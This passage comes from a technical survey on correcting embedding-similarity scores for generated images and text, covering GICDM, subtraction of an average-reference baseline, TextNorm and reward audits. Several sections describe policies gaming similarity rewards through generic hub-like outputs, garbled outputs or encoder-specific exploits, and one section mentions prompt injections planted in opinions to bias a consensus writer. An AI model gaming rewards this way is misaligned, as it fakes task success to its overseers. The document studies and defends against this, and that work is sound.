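Most of these methods were designed for a fixed set of points, so applying them to generated outputs, which may be nothing like the references, raises a new problem. Salvy and colleagues address it for image generators with GICDM (Generative Iterative Contextual Dissimilarity Measure), the most complete attempt so far to correct a score for such outputs.

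The method first applies NICDM repeatedly to the real images until every image has nearly the same average distance to its neighbours. Earlier researchers had dismissed this repeated version as too slow for little benefit, but it reduced hubness more than the alternatives in all 17 combinations of dataset and encoder that Salvy and colleagues tested. The result is a scaling factor $\delta_i$ for each real image, with corrected distances

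$$d'(x_i,x_j)=d(x_i,x_j)\,\delta_i\,\delta_j.$$

Hubs get large factors, which increase their distances to other points. This step uses only real images, so adding many generated images can't change how distance is measured.

Each generated image $y$ then gets its own factor from its distances to the real images:

$$\delta_y=\frac{\bar\mu}{\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}_{K+1}(y)}\delta_i\,d(y,x_i)}.$$

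Here $\mathcal{N}_{K+1}(y)$ is the set of the $K+1$ real images nearest to $y$ after correction, and $\bar\mu$ is the average neighbour distance that the real images now share. This factor doesn't depend on any other generated image.

However bad a generated image is, the formula gives it the same average distance to its neighbours as a real image has. Neither an image far from all the real ones nor one in the empty centre of the data should count as realistic, but the formula gives the first a small factor that pulls it in and the second a large factor that moves it out to a normal distance.

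GICDM therefore adds a filter. It compares $\delta_y$ with $\bar\delta$, the average factor of the real images near $y$, and rejects $y$ if

$$\frac{|\bar\delta-\delta_y|}{\bar\delta}>T,$$

where $T$ is the 95th percentile of the same quantity among the real images. A rejected image gets no credit for realism and doesn't count towards coverage. The filter can fail near the crossover dimension, where the centre is about as far from the data points as they are from one another, so GICDM applies it at two neighbourhood sizes, one ten times the other. An image must pass at both. Because of how $T$ is defined, each size should reject about 5% of perfectly genuine images, and the two together up to 10%.

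All three steps were necessary in the test on non-overlapping spheres described earlier, where the correct score is 0. The real points came from two spheres in a ratio of 60 to 40, and the generated points came from two spheres with the radii and proportions swapped. Scaling without the filter overcorrected the generated points. Filtering at one neighbourhood size left a false spike in the realism score at certain dimensions. Filtering at two sizes brought the score to 0 at every dimension.

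GICDM improved the results of two metrics on a published set of 30 synthetic tests for metrics that evaluate generated images. Clipped Density, which measures how realistic the generated images are, passed 23 tests with GICDM, up from 18. Clipped Coverage, which measures how much of the variety in the real images the generated images reproduce, passed 22, up from 18.

Salvy and colleagues also compared scores with human judgments for 42 sets of generated images, measuring how often volunteers failed to tell generated images from real ones. The table gives the correlation between this rate and each metric, with the metrics computed using the encoder DINOv3.

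| Metric | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, an older measure of realism | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Clipped Density | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Clipped Density with GICDM | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Clipped Density agreed with people less well than the older metric on all three collections before the correction, but agreed best on all three after it. The results were not statistically significant for a fourth collection, of faces, or for the encoders other than DINOv2 and DINOv3.

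A further test used classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes an image generator follow its label more closely. Guidance usually makes images more realistic but less varied. For one ImageNet generator, uncorrected Clipped Coverage rose from 0.64 to 0.83 with guidance, which would mean variety had increased. With GICDM it fell from 0.79 to 0.55, as expected. Clipped Density rose either way, from 0.74 to 1.62 without the correction and from 0.86 to 1.15 with it. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic tests, because nobody measured the variety of these images independently. Coverage could really increase if the unguided images were too poor to resemble many real ones.

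GICDM works only with metrics that tolerate outliers among the real images. It also gives a score of zero to any image that fails the filter, however close the image comes to passing, so using it as a reward would lose the dense signal that makes similarity rewards attractive.

### Subtracting the similarity to an average reference

Some developers have put a candidate term directly into a training reward. Pappone and colleagues, who train a model to explain medical-school entrance questions, use

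$$R=4\,\big[\cos(e_y,e_x)-\cos(e_y,m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the average embedding of a random set of explanations from the dataset. They added the second term because explanations generally have high cosines with one another, and the factor of 4 to spread the result over the range from 0 to 1. The term does more than lower the scores, since it differs between candidates and GRPO doesn't cancel it. It penalises explanations that resemble the average explanation.

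The formula slightly overcorrects. Taking the cosine with $m$ divides by the length of $m$, so the reward subtracts $e_y\cdot m/\|m\|$ instead of $e_y\cdot m$. Leaving out the factor of 4, a fixed output then has an average score over the bank of

$$-(1-\|m\|)\,\cos(e_y,m).$$

This is negative for ordinary text, and it rises as the output's embedding points further away from the mean. In the earlier three-dimensional bank, with mean $(0.6,0,0)$ and reference $(0.6,0,0.8)$, the slightly related candidate $(0.6,0.79,0.125)$ gets −0.14. An unrelated candidate that avoids the shared direction, $(0.3,0.954,0)$, scores higher, at −0.12. Subtracting $e_y\cdot m$ instead gives 0.10 and 0, which ranks them correctly. The error shrinks as the mean gets longer, so it probably did little harm with explanations that were already very similar. A developer can avoid it by not normalising $m$.

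Even then, a copy of the reference no longer gets the highest possible score. With the reference above, a copy scores 0.64 under $e_y\cdot(e_x-m)$, while the vector $(0,0,1)$ scores 0.80 because it exaggerates what distinguishes this reference from the average one. There may be no text with that embedding, but capping the reward at the copy's score, which a developer can compute in advance, would remove the incentive to look for one.

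Pappone and colleagues combined this reward with rewards for the correct answer, the output format and visible reasoning, and trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO. Three language models then compared the explanations in pairs. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a larger gap between two ratings means a higher expected share of wins for the higher-rated side.

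| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Cosine minus baseline | 1554 |
| Cosine minus baseline, plus ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 1507 |
| Score from a language model acting as judge | 1481 |
| No training (original model) | 1467 |

The gap of 47 points between the first and third rows corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. In a separate reasoning test, the cosine, ROUGE and judge rewards all led to about 58% accuracy, so the advantage was only in the explanations. The experiment supports embedding rewards in general, but it does not isolate the effect of the baseline term, because Pappone and colleagues report no run without it.

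Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a dissertation from Toulouse, uses the same reward for a different task. A language model reads several people's opinions on a policy question and writes a consensus statement. One of the opinions may contain a prompt injection, an instruction meant to make the model favour one view or ignore the others. The reference $e_x$ is the statement that the model wrote for the same question without an attack, and $m$ is the average embedding of 3,000 random statements, also written without attacks:

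$$R=2\,\big[\cos(e_y,e_x)-\cos(e_y,m)\big].$$

A statement therefore earns little for sounding like a typical consensus statement. The training used GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a relative of GRPO, for 4,500 steps with six statements per prompt. Two further rewards were based on format and agreement with the majority. The majority reward matters because encoders often give a sentence and its negation nearly the same embedding, and subtracting a baseline doesn't fix that. The dissertation doesn't include a separate test of the baseline term either.

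### Contrasting the prompt with similar prompts

An average reference is a weak opponent, because almost any relevant output is closer to its own reference than to the average. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, use harder ones. Their method, TextNorm, scores an image $y$ against its prompt $x_0$ and also against $m$ similar prompts with different meanings. For "two dogs", these could be "three dogs" and "three cats". If $r$ is the original reward, the corrected one is

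$$r'(x_0,y)=\frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}.$$

Anything that raises an image's score equally for all these prompts cancels out. Suppose a glossy image scores 0.30 for its own prompt and 0.29 for each of two contrasting prompts. A plainer image scores 0.27 for the same prompt and 0.22 and 0.21 for the contrasting ones. The glossy image has the higher original reward. With $\tau=0.01$, the plainer image has the higher corrected reward, 0.99 compared with 0.58.

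The researchers tested this on 27,500 images for 550 prompts. Three people labelled each image as matching its prompt or not. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the reward ranks a matching image above a non-matching one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The original reward is PickScore, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences.

| Reward | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| Contrasted with random prompts | 0.641 |
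| Contrasted with prompts written by a language model | 0.780 |
| Same, combined with a second reward model | 0.822 |

Random prompts made the reward much worse. If unrelated prompts contributed almost nothing to the sum, as Kim and colleagues had argued, the order of the images would have stayed nearly the same. Either the scores for random prompts vary between images in ways that add noise, or so many corrected rewards were rounded to 1 that images became tied. Rewards that subtract the similarity to a random average may have the same problem, although they use a difference instead of this formula and compare texts instead of images. The second reward model contributed more than twice as much as the contrasting prompts.

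Kim and colleagues then optimised images against the combined version in three ways. They picked the best of up to 256 images, fine-tuned the generator on its highest-scoring images, and trained it with reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, human raters judged the generator trained with TextNorm better at matching the prompt about twice as often as they favoured its rivals, and image quality was about the same. After reinforcement learning, its advantage in matching the prompt was even larger, but its image quality was worse.

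The researchers suspect that quality suffered because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that were mainly about matching the prompt. The formula may also be a reason, since good image quality tends to raise the score for every prompt, and contrasting prompts cancels that increase along with any unwanted bias. A developer who wants quality would have to reward it separately.

TextNorm has the strongest evidence from optimisation of any correction in this section, but the trained version also used two reward models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrasting prompts. The threshold for Tibetan and the two baseline rewards have been used in successful training runs, but no comparison isolates their effects either. The evidence for CSLS, NICDM, mutual proximity, nearest neighbour normalisation and GICDM comes only from search, classification and the evaluation of finished outputs.

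### What a corrected score needs before training

A candidate's correction should depend on the references, not on the other candidates. Suppose a developer computes $\rho(y)$ in CSLS from the other answers in a batch. Seven near-identical good answers have a cosine of 0.90 with the reference and 0.98 with one another. One poor answer has a cosine of 0.65 with the reference and 0.40 with the rest. Leaving out the reference term, the good answers get $1.80-0.98=0.82$ and the poor one gets $1.30-0.40=0.90$. The poor answer scores higher because the correction counts the good answers' similarity to one another as hubness. Developers can avoid this by computing all averages from a bank fixed before training starts.

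The score also needs a check for outputs that are far from all references, because subtracting a candidate's closeness to its neighbours leaves only relative closeness. In the bank of 100 references, a garbled output might have a cosine of 0.30 with its reference and 0.05 with its nearest other references. It is less similar to its reference than random text is, yet nearest neighbour normalisation gives it 0.25, more than the fair attempt's 0.20. A minimum raw cosine would exclude it, and here that minimum could be 0.36, the average for mismatched references. GICDM's filter has the same purpose. Such a threshold does nothing about hubs on its own, but it is useful for excluding these outputs.

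### Audits with known bad outputs

The simplest audit is to score every output against every reference, including those for other prompts. In the resulting table, the diagonal holds the correct pairs, and hub candidates have high average scores off the diagonal. Repeating the audit during training shows where an increase in reward comes from. If the diagonal average rises by 0.10 and the off-diagonal average by 0.08, the model has mostly learned to resemble all references. When the references share a legitimate topic or format, part of the off-diagonal rise may be real progress.

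Passing this test is necessary but not enough. In *RECOM*, a sentence encoder's cosine similarity separated real pairs from random ones by more than two standard deviations, but separated the language models from one another by less than 0.1. A reward can therefore detect irrelevant answers very well and still be nearly useless for telling a good answer from a better one, which later training depends on. Testing for this ability requires pairs of outputs that people have already ranked by quality.

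Fixed outputs need a separate test, because the policy's current outputs may not include the answers that would exploit the reward. A developer can score a few generic answers against the whole bank, along with the reference closest to the mean and any text found by a deliberate search. None should score higher on average than random pairs do. The test should also include empty and shuffled outputs, since trained metrics such as COMET score them well above zero. Handling empty outputs with a rule is safer, and Wang and colleagues do this by giving no reward for a missing or empty answer.

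The last audit uses a second encoder that is not used to train the policy. If the training score keeps rising while the second encoder's score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting something specific to the first encoder. The second encoder should differ from the first in training data as well as size, because related encoders can share a bias. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than disagreement, since some of the constructed hubs described earlier fooled encoders that had not been used to build them. A developer can also add the second encoder to the reward, which helped in TextNorm, but then needs a third for the audit.
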